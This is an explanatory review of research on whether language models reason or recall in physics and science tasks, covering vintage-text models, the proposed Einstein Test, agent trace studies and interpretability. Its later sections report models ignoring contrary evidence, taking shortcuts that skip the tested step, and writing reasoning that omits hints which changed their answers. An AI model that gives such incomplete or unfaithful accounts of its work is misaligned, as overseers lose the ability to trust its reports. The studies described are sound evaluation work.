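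Yang and colleagues also included one scene with ordinary physics, which tests for the opposite mistake. Across the 12 models, the judge rejected 36% of the reports on that scene, either for claiming that a law had changed or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. DeepSeek Flash, for example, concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it after an equal push. The ball was already moving before each push, and the tile was only decoration.

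## Models trained only on texts from before a discovery

Changed-law tests build their invented worlds from forces and rules that physicists already know. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, was new to everyone in 1915, so rediscovering it would be a better test of finding something new. The theory appears in the training data of every modern language model, so this test needs a model trained only on text from before the discovery. Such a cutoff is the language-model version of a held-out-regime test, where the discovery itself is held out.

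### The 1911 proposal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long used Einstein as a benchmark for AI. In remarks quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. In February 2026 he proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives something like general relativity by itself. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence, meaning that it has the full range of human cognitive abilities.

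The choice of year makes a big difference because Einstein had already published one of the theory's main ideas by then. In 1907 he realised that a person falling from a roof feels no weight, and concluded that nobody can distinguish gravity from acceleration within a small region, which physicists call the equivalence principle. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that he still needed the mathematics of curved space, for which he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann in 1912, and field equations that link the curvature of space and time to the matter and energy in it. He published wrong equations in 1913 and the right ones in November 1915.

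A model trained on the physics journals up to 1911 would therefore start with the equivalence principle. Deriving the rest of general relativity would be a remarkable achievement, but the test would leave out the step that looks most like a leap. With a cutoff at the end of 1906, the model would have to come up with the principle itself.

The early date does have one advantage for scoring. In 1911 Einstein used the equivalence principle to predict that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 0.83 seconds of arc. The finished theory of general relativity doubles this figure because it also accounts for the curvature of space. A model that gave the smaller figure would have reached only the 1911 result.

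### The Einstein Test

Five researchers published a fuller protocol in 2026, called the Einstein Test, which covers any major breakthrough. An AI system's developers first submit its design and training procedure to a testing team. An expert committee then picks a historical discovery and assembles everything known before it, which the system can train on and consult during the test. The testers describe the problems scientists faced at the time. The system may request experiments, and the team supplies the results if people of the period could have obtained them. The test ends when the system reports success, gives a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it.

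Some details would cause problems. For special relativity, the researchers suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation is a prediction of the theory that nobody had observed in 1905, so the question gives away much of the answer. The researchers themselves warn against this kind of "guiding hand". Einstein would also have failed under the stopping rule, because he believed his 1913 equations, which were wrong.

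Formal equivalence is a doubtful standard too. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects moving through it shorten just enough to hide the effect. By 1904 he had nearly the same equations that Einstein derived a year later from two simple principles. A system could copy Lorentz's equations from its training data and arguably pass, so the committee would also have to judge the assumptions behind them.

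### Three models with old knowledge

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on historical text. Nobody has yet run Hassabis's experiment with these models, but they show how difficult it would be. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest, which was trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained mostly on books in Harvard's library. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900.

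Luo and colleagues compared all three. They asked each model about 1,744 historical events, some before its cutoff and some after, and had a modern model grade the answers. They also tested the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. Developers measure text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one.

| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | talkie |
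|---|---|---|---|
| Training text ends | about 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
| Parameters | 3.3 billion | 7.24 billion | 13 billion |
| Tokens of text | 22 billion | 54 billion | 260 billion |
| Earlier events: correct detail and year | 5.6% | 6.2% | 34.5% |
| Later events: some correct detail | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| School science questions | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.6% |

On the science questions, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing and TypewriterLM only slightly better. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. Part of the gap comes from the tests' modern wording and content. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in old-fashioned prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Even so, a model that does poorly on school science is unlikely to derive general relativity, whatever the cutoff date of its training texts.

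Two of the models also have cutoff dates that don't suit the proposal well. Talkie's training text comes from a time when general relativity was already famous, and GPT-1900 would have to discover special relativity first. TypewriterLM's cutoff is close to the right one. Luo and colleagues mention the Einstein test as a use for such models, but they tested only general ability and whether the model's knowledge stayed within the cutoff.

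### A cipher and a beam of light

Levine and colleagues tested talkie on writing Python, a programming language that didn't exist in 1930. They gave vintage models of several sizes a few example programs and asked for new ones. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than similar models trained on web text, although the vintage models slowly improved with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

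In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copied the encoder with small random changes could also produce the answer within 100 attempts. A better test would be a cipher that numbers the letters from 0 to 25, multiplies each number by 5 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 26. Changing a sign would not produce the decoder, which must multiply by 21 because 5 × 21 = 105, and 105 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26.

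Talkie's predictions about the future look more like a blend of its training texts than reasoning. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days by 2026. Fast liners had already been crossing the Atlantic in under a week since the 1880s, so talkie had probably mixed older texts with newer ones instead of continuing the trend.

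Hla's experiments come closest to a test of discovery in physics. One of his problems was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were only a wave, a brighter beam should throw them out faster. In fact, brightness changes only their number, while the colour of the light determines their speed. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets of size

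E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant that Planck had introduced. Violet light with a wavelength of 400 nanometres comes in packets of 3.1 electronvolts. Sodium needs about 2.3 electronvolts to release an electron, so the electron can leave with up to 0.8. Orange light at 600 nanometres has packets of only 2.1, which are too small however bright the lamp is.

GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on reporting in *Nature*. This resembles Einstein's idea, but a law would have to specify how the energy of each pulse depends on colour. The model mostly failed, producing plausible physical language without connecting the phenomena. The pulses could easily have come from its training text, since the physicist George Stokes proposed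 in the late 1890s that X-rays were a stream of independent pulses in the ether.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the published description of one version of GPT-1900, lists a physics score of 0.58. Hla had trained the model further on physics texts, then on sample answers, and finally by rewarding it for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. The score is hard to interpret because the description does not define its scale. It is also the highest score reached during training, so it probably overstates how well the model would do on new problems. A later version did better.

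### How later knowledge gets in

Talkie's makers filtered out documents that mention anything after its cutoff date, but an earlier version could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name his New Deal laws. The present version still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later information can get through the filter because some old books have modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record wrong dates.

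Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to journals and other series. Some volumes in their main source carried the year the series began, so a volume from 1964 could pass as one from before 1913. This matters particularly for physics, because many of its leading journals began in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and a single misdated volume could contain a full account of general relativity.

The low leak rates in the table are only partly reassuring. Talkie gave some correct detail on 0.9% of 1,025 later events, or about nine. But it did so for only 53% of the earlier events, most of which its training text had presumably covered. If it recalled leaked events equally well, its training text would cover about 17 of the later ones. The real number is probably higher, since a model is less likely to remember an event it saw on only one stray page. Questions about famous events would also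 fail to detect a leaked physics paper.

Fine-tuning with modern models can also introduce later knowledge. Talkie's makers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. A grader trained on texts about relativity could reward answers that lean towards the theory without ever stating it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training makes talkie less faithful to its period, and a smaller version wrote in the numbered lists common on the web after being trained this way.

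The event questions don't show that talkie gained much knowledge this way. Fine-tuning tripled the share of later events on which it gave some correct detail, from 0.3 to 0.9%, but the share for earlier events rose sixfold, from 8.8 to 53.3%, so it may just have become better at answering. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Its practice answers could use only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote 1,000 of the questions, which people then checked, and a fine-tuned copy of TypewriterLM generated most of the others.

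The evidence in the prompt can also reveal the answer. An evaluator who tells GPT-1900 about the photoelectric effect has already picked one puzzle from the hundreds that physicists were working on. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which leads almost directly to the equivalence principle. Success after that hint would be weak evidence that the model could have found the principle on its own. A fairer prompt would include many unsolved problems of the period, including some that led to no discovery.

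### Too little old text

Removing later text also makes the model weaker. Only 70 million of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens, about 0.13%, come from its dedicated collection of scientific papers, although its books cover science too. Language is another limitation, because Einstein published his early work on relativity in German, while talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English.

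Text quality is also a problem, because the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on conventional machine transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription models make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A corpus ending in 1911 would be smaller, so a full-strength version of Hassabis's experiment may have to wait for training methods that need much less text. Developers could also generate practice problems in mathematics and old physics, as long as no modern knowledge got into them.

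### Asking a modern model to forget

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1911 would be much easier than training one only on texts from before then, but the model would still have its later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such prompts do not reliably suppress that knowledge, especially when it is connected to the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model playing a physicist of 1911 might never mention curved space, yet still pick Mercury's slightly irregular orbit as the anomaly most worth studying, which few physicists of the time would have done.

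Another approach is to disguise the discovery. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and asks models to reconstruct the solutions. This method can be used with today's strongest models, but a model may recognise the structure of a problem even when the words have changed.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how hard it is to rule out recall. In its experiment, a language model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival explanations was the reinterpretation, as Einstein's theory was when compared with Lorentz's ether theory. The test covered three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names, but only 48% of the time when the researchers replaced them, which is no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that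 the model seems to recall the episodes instead of judging them.

Taken separately, the results make that conclusion doubtful. On Einstein and Lorentz, the model was right every time, with or without names, so it either recognised the disguised case or judged it correctly without recognising it. On the invented episodes, its accuracy fell from 83% to 25% when the names were replaced, even though there was no history to recall. The names may have made the problems easier to understand. With 12 trials per episode, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

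### Zahavy's argument about leaps

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that better historical models wouldn't solve the problem, because language models lack a kind of thinking that Einstein used. The argument has five steps:

1. Deduction starts from a theory's basic assumptions, or axioms, so it cannot supply them.
2. Induction finds general rules in data. Einstein had almost no data that Newton's theory got wrong, so there was no error to push him towards a new rule.
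3. The equivalence principle must therefore have come from something else, which Zahavy calls abduction: guessing a cause or rule that would explain a surprising fact.
4. Einstein made this guess by imagining a physical experience. A person in an elevator accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall as they do on Earth, so acceleration and gravity might be the same thing.
5. Language models can do induction and deduction, but have no physical experience or simulation to ground such a guess. They therefore cannot make the leap.

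Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He proposes connecting future systems to simulated worlds where they can intervene, for instance by cutting the elevator's cable.

The first step is true of any fixed set of axioms, but an axiom of one theory can be a consequence of another. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a reply in which a physicist named Zheng-Xin made this point. Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. That is a good objection to the claim that general relativity always requires a leap, but a model trained only on texts up to 1911 could not take Feynman's route, because quantum field theory did not exist yet.

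The second step leaves out a regularity in the data. In Newton's theory, an object's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown the two to be equal to within about one part in a billion. Newton's theory allows this but doesn't explain it. A learner that prefers simple explanations could look for a theory with only one kind of mass, even if the old theory's predictions were nearly perfect.

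Zahavy anticipates this reply. He writes that general relativity looks simple in hindsight, but that Einstein had to work through far more complicated equations to reach it. A system that always chose the simplest next step would have explained Mercury's orbit with an undiscovered planet, as astronomers did. This is a strong argument against a search that never accepts a temporary increase in complexity, but a program can keep exploring several complicated theories at once.

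The fifth step is the hardest to defend. Zahavy says that ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver must infer a hidden rule from a few examples, require an abductive leap. Models have since become very good at such tasks, and GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the interactive version. Zahavy's remaining claim is that models cannot invent the imagined experience that prompts the guess. But nobody has shown that reading the many written descriptions of falling and riding in lifts is not enough.

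Balani and Panda also summarise a related reply from Michael Farmer, who says that some discoveries consist of noticing that two separately developed ideas have the same structure. A diagram or an equation can be enough to show this. The equivalence principle may be one such discovery. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment with Vafa, sees signs of new concepts in current AI. He calls the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a genuine conceptual advance, though he does not rank it with Einstein's work.

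### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda's own paper, from August 2026, replaces Einstein with Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy. In 1900 Planck avoided this by assuming that energy comes in packets of size hν. He didn't imagine himself inside an oven, so Balani and Panda conclude that discovery does not require bodily experience. What it does require, they argue, is that mistakes become costly enough to force a change of rule:

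∂E_cost/∂ε > 0

Here ε is the size of the error and E_cost is the physical energy the computation uses. The condition fails in a language model with fixed weights because a wrong answer uses no more energy than a right one. The model's uncertainty also doesn't reliably rise with its errors. In experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin that Balani and Panda cite, a model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered every question about established results but only 17% of those that required extrapolation, and its measured uncertainty was almost the same for both.

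Planck is a good counterexample to Zahavy's fourth step as a general account of discovery, but a weaker example of discovery without data. He found his radiation formula in October 1900 by adjusting an older formula to fit new infrared measurements, and introduced the energy packets two months later to derive it. Historians generally doubt that the infinite energy was what worried him. Balani and Panda themselves note that his formula fitted the data before he explained it, so the discovery relied partly on induction.

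Balani and Panda's condition about energy use is also much less well supported than the counterexample. Nobody has shown that a human brain uses more energy when a person believes a false theory of radiation. A model can also respond to errors without using extra energy for them, because a failed prediction can become part of its next input. In the *DiscoverPhysics* experiments, Claude changed its proposed law after seeing particles reverse direction. Balani and Panda propose a fair test, to build a system that meets their condition and see whether its hypotheses improve, but they have not run it.

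### What a pass or a failure would mean

A pass would refute the claim that language models cannot make such discoveries, provided that nothing had leaked. How much it showed would depend on what the model had at the start:

| Starting point | What reaching general relativity would show |
|---|---|
| Text up to 1906, with no hints | The model found a new principle and built a theory on it |
| Text up to 1911 | It developed a theory from a principle already in print |
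| The requirements Einstein had set for the theory by 1913 | It found equations that satisfy known conditions |

An evaluator could also use the table to investigate a failure, starting with the 1906 text and adding hints one at a time. If the model succeeded as soon as it received the equivalence principle, that would support Zahavy's view that the leap is the obstacle. If it still failed when given all the requirements, the problem would more likely be the mathematics. Talkie's makers already use a "modern twin" as a control, a model with the same design but trained on web text. If the twin could not complete the derivation either, the historical model's failure would be weak evidence about its ability to make discoveries.

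A model's failure to find general relativity would be weak evidence alone, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same knowledge and also failed. One success could be lucky, especially if the developers made hundreds of attempts and announced only the best. Evaluators would need to count every attempt and test many discoveries, including less famous ones that several people made independently, which would give a fairer idea of what a capable scientist of the period could do.

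## What reasoning traces and model internals can show

If a model trained on old texts did derive general relativity, evaluators would want to see its working before deciding what the success meant. Process evidence, which shows how a solver reached an answer, might settle questions that scores leave open. For example, anyone reading the working for the pendulum released from 90 degrees could see whether the solver started from energy conservation or quoted the textbook series.

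Evaluators can examine the reasoning an AI model writes before answering, the experiments it chooses, how it uses the results, and the computation inside its network.

### Agents in eight laboratories

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents (language models connected to tools) more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Four mostly require following a procedure: simulating molecules, placing a molecule on a crystal surface, building a machine-learning model of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, requires searching through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent has to work out something hidden: a compound's structure from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or the resistors in a circuit.

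The researchers then analysed a sample of traces, the full records of what an agent wrote, did and saw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or judgment. In a second pass, it drew arrows between related steps, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. A program searched these diagrams for patterns. If no arrow led from a piece of evidence to a later step, the agent had ignored it.

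Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the 619 coded traces, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*. They made a claim they never tested in 53% of the traces, and revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

A reasoning trace can show that a model dismissed evidence against its answer, which a score would miss. In one trace, Claude was identifying a compound and simulated the spectrum of its best candidate, an isopropyl ester. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. Claude wrote that the compound therefore "isn't isopropyl ester", but then blamed the difference on errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

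The 68% figure is less convincing than the example. The coding rules count every tool result as evidence, even a list of files, which may be why the rate was higher in the procedural domains (82%) than in those with something hidden to find (60%). Under the rules, Claude also had to leave out an arrow when unsure, so some evidence that looks ignored may have been used. Human reviewers agreed with 95.7% of its annotations on 25 traces, but they seem to have mainly checked the arrows it drew, not the ones it left out.

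Counting traces with at least one lapse also penalises long investigations. An agent that fails to use one result in ten would have at least one lapse in 41% of traces with five results and 88% of traces with 20.

The 26% figure has a different problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The rates for each model give a better idea of how they handled contradictions:

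| Share of traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence at least once | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

More of Claude's traces contain a revised hypothesis than an unresolved contradiction, although some may contain both. Claude also ignored evidence in more traces than either of the other two models, possibly because it made the most tool calls. These numbers may not be fully reliable, because the paper's appendix gives Claude's revision rate as 4% in the text and 41% in the table. All three models are also well behind current ones.

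An agent can also revise its beliefs without recording the change. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. When the software required it to record its beliefs and the evidence for them, the agent went through the whole cycle from hypothesis to verdict. The amount of revision in a trace therefore depends partly on what the software requires the agent to record.

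### How human scientists would score

Ríos-García and colleagues compare the agents with an ideal of scientific method rather than with chemists doing the same tasks. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that human scientists revisit their ideas and change their minds as needed, whereas an AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". Good scientists may do this over months of work, but he gave no figures for how often people do.

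*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason as evidence that people, too, don't spontaneously question their own hypotheses without training. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase, but many people guessed something narrower, such as going up by two, and proposed only triples that fitted their guess.

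Human scientists would probably also do badly on the 68% measure. A chemist who checked the colour of a solution ten times and mentioned two of the observations would count as ignoring evidence. People do much of their thinking silently, so a laboratory notebook would contain even fewer explicit revisions than an agent's trace. For a fair comparison, chemists would have to solve the same problems with the same tools while thinking aloud, as the physicists did in Chi and colleagues' study. The same coder would also have to label the chemists' transcripts.

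### Short routes and shortcuts

Physicists often notice a principle that makes most of a calculation unnecessary. In *PhySense*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 380 problems that have such shortcuts, to test whether language models use them. In one problem, resistors connect the points of a five-by-five grid. One corner is at 0 volts, the opposite corner is at V and a third corner is at V/2. The solver must identify which of five statements about the voltages at other points are true.

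Solving the whole circuit means finding 22 unknown voltages. But if you reflect the grid across the diagonal through the V/2 corner and replace each voltage with V minus that voltage, you get the same circuit. Points on that diagonal don't move, so the voltage at each must equal V minus itself. Each is therefore at V/2, and three of the statements follow immediately.

The symmetry argument that Xu and colleagues present as the whole solution is not quite complete. The other two statements put V/4 at one point and 3V/4 at its mirror image, and symmetry shows only that they are both true or both false. To rule them out, a solver needs a further argument, for example that current is most concentrated near the corners, so the voltage changes fastest there. A model may therefore have good reason to keep working after it notices the symmetry.

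Xu and colleagues tested seven models: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The four reasoning models wrote roughly 10,000 tokens per problem and the others about 1,000, while a physicist's solution takes about 100. From this gap, Xu and colleagues infer that the models lack principle-based reasoning. But a model's count includes every false start and check, while the physicist's omits any thinking that wasn't written down. Length is therefore weak evidence about whether a model reasoned from first principles or retrieved a pattern. The models tested are also several generations old now.

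Dan, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Symbolic or Numerical?*, examined how models worked through 193 textbook problems. DeepSeek-R1 usually rearranged the equations in symbols and put in the numbers at the end. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, mostly put in numbers from the start. R1 averaged 75.9% across three fields and V3 averaged 59.5%, but V3 did slightly better in classical dynamics (65.2% against 62.5%).

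Working in symbols makes it easier to see which law an answer depends on, but it doesn't show that the solver derived anything, since a student can rearrange a memorised formula in symbols.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) checked directly whether solutions skip the step the problem was supposed to test, which they call "solution hacking". Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and the researchers used these labels to develop an automatic judge. Across the frontier models they tested, the judge found shortcuts behind 8 to 44% of correct answers. In physics, 66% of the shortcuts were cases of guessing a formula and then fitting or checking it, which looks a lot like template recall.

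Excluding answers that rely on shortcuts can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the problems right and Kimi K3 got 46.9%, but Kimi led 41.7% to 38.0% after the answers the judge rejected were excluded. The judge agreed with the experts on about three quarters of solutions and found only 61% of the shortcuts they had found, so it is not accurate enough to determine which model is better when the scores are this close.

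Some of the verdicts are also debatable. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory they expected. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so a match proves the answer is right.

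### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

All of these studies depend on the written reasoning being an accurate record of how the model got its answer. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate account should mention it. In 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

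In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers to the user, so an evaluator who reads only the final explanation will miss many of these acknowledgments. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

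A hint can change a model's answer without any written intermediate steps, but a long calculation usually requires them. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before producing the next token. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. When an answer depends on these written steps, they are more likely to show how the model reached it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, but also for "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

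Interpreting reasoning traces is a serious problem when the physics is familiar. A model that has memorized the answer, 2.37 seconds, can also write out the energy derivation, because that is in textbooks too. The derivation would be correct, but reading it would not reveal whether the model used it to get the answer.

Researchers can learn more by interfering with the written steps. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, did this for addition, using versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from three successive stages of training. All three versions were more accurate when given the final version's written working. Dalton also blocked the model from reading back particular statements. In the final version, blocking statements about carries, the digits that pass from one column to the next, changed later predictions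 more than blocking random statements did. The middle version was similarly sensitive to statements about carries, but its working improved accuracy less, which suggests that a model can depend on its written steps even when they aren't very good.

### How networks add

The remaining option is to look inside the network. Arithmetic is a good place to start because researchers know every intermediate result that a correct method could use. The clearest case is clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 7 = 4 because the count starts again after 12. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) recounts work from 2023 which found that small transformers place numbers around a circle and add them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. These add up to 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, the position of 4.

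A network can do this with ordinary multiplication and addition if it stores the sine and cosine of each angle, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It can use several circles at once, on which the numbers are spaced differently, to separate neighbouring answers more clearly.

Researchers can check such an explanation by removing parts of the network's activity. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), networks trained on modular arithmetic, the general form of clock arithmetic, kept working when, in one part of the network, researchers kept only the average activity and five wave patterns like these. The networks needed those patterns to perform well. This is much stronger evidence than a written explanation because it shows what the answer depends on.

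The circle method is a general algorithm, since it works for every pair of numbers, including pairs absent from training. But if the law changed, for example to a ten-hour clock, the angles learned for 12 hours would give wrong answers, and the network would have to learn new ones. An algorithm can therefore cover every case under one law and still fail the dependence test when the law changes.

Large language models seem to add and subtract in a messier way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, including two versions of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to explain most of its correct answers. On the problem 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the inputs. For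 example, if some neurons favour answers between 150 and 180 and others favour answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and a third group of neurons can pick out 158.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorise the answers nor use a robust algorithm. However, *Close enough?* (2026) summarises evidence that pretrained models also use waves to represent numbers, with slow waves for their rough size and fast ones for remainders. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) cautions that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

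Training also affects whether a network represents the carry explicitly. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small network learned to do so when trained on multiplication in a suitable format. The paper suggests that large pretrained models don't because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

Finding a quantity inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Dalton could read the carries from Olmo's internal activity with a simple probe. He then tried to replace the internal signal for "no carry" with the signal for "carry one", or the reverse, which should have changed one digit of the answer. In the final version of the model, one method produced the expected answer in 8 of 64 cases, and another never did. The model may not rely on that signal, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place.

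Researchers can't yet say for certain how a seven-billion-parameter model adds two numbers, so they are a long way from determining how a frontier model solved a physics problem.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to look for the training documents that shaped an answer. Influence functions estimate how much the answer would have changed if a document had counted for slightly more in training. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues used them on two language models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type, and they often showed how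 to solve them with a formula or computer code.

This is good evidence that the models reused facts in one case and procedures in the other. It also makes it unlikely that the models recalled the mathematical answers verbatim, though the researchers searched only a sample of the training data. It doesn't show whether the models recalled a formula or derived it, because a worked example of the slope formula would help with both. The method also needs access to the training data.

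### Changing the evidence behind a trace

Zhang and Li (2026) explain in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* why a single trace can never show whether an AI reasoned from first principles or retrieved a pattern. For any trace, two agents could produce the same steps and answer on the original data but respond differently if the data changed. No one could tell them apart by reading the trace more carefully, just as no one could tell Block's machine from a person by reading a transcript.

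Zhang and Li took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and made versions of the data files in which the evidence for the answer was missing or pointed to a different answer. Three recent Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. In just 41% of cases, the agent answered correctly, responded when the evidence disappeared and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

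When the evidence was missing, the agents stated in 35% of runs that the data couldn't decide the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. One agent had to name the gene that identifies a type of blood-vessel cell. It noted that PECAM1 was not in the data, then answered PECAM1 as "the only option left".

That may have been reasonable, because PECAM1 is a standard marker for those cells and the question required a choice. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, credit for the original answer fell by more than half. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict well-established findings, though most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal contained no mention of a conflict.

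The most informative experiment replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but with the real names they often relied on what they recalled about the genes instead. Their traces alone would not have established this. A language model that graded condensed traces against the original answers nearly always preferred the runs that ignored the reversed evidence.

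Reasoning traces are more useful for explaining a test's result than for replacing the test. In *DiscoverPhysics*, for example, DeepSeek-R1's trace made it possible to distinguish its wrong law from its correct deduction. A model that gives a good derivation of a familiar result still needs to be tested with a changed law. If a model that derives 2.37 seconds for the pendulum also derives 1.95 seconds in the invented world with a different energy law, its trace and its answer support each other.

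## What the evidence implies for forecasts of automated research

Changing the laws or the data in a test can show what a particular answer depended on. Forecasters face the broader question of how soon AI systems will carry out research tasks, or whole projects, with little or no human help. Two arguments about automated research start from the difference between retrieval and reasoning but reach opposite conclusions.

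### Why automation might lag behind test scores

The cautious argument runs as follows:

1. Benchmarks mostly reward familiar material.
2. Research requires reasoning beyond familiar material.
3. AI models fail on unfamiliar material.
4. Automated research will therefore arrive later than benchmark scores suggest.

Lu and colleagues describe this pattern in theoretical physics. They write that in early attempts to reproduce published research, models carried out the standard procedures correctly but failed at the key non-standard step, such as finding a new proof technique. They want developers to train models on physics reasoning and give them tools for checking results, and they don't conclude that automation is hopeless.

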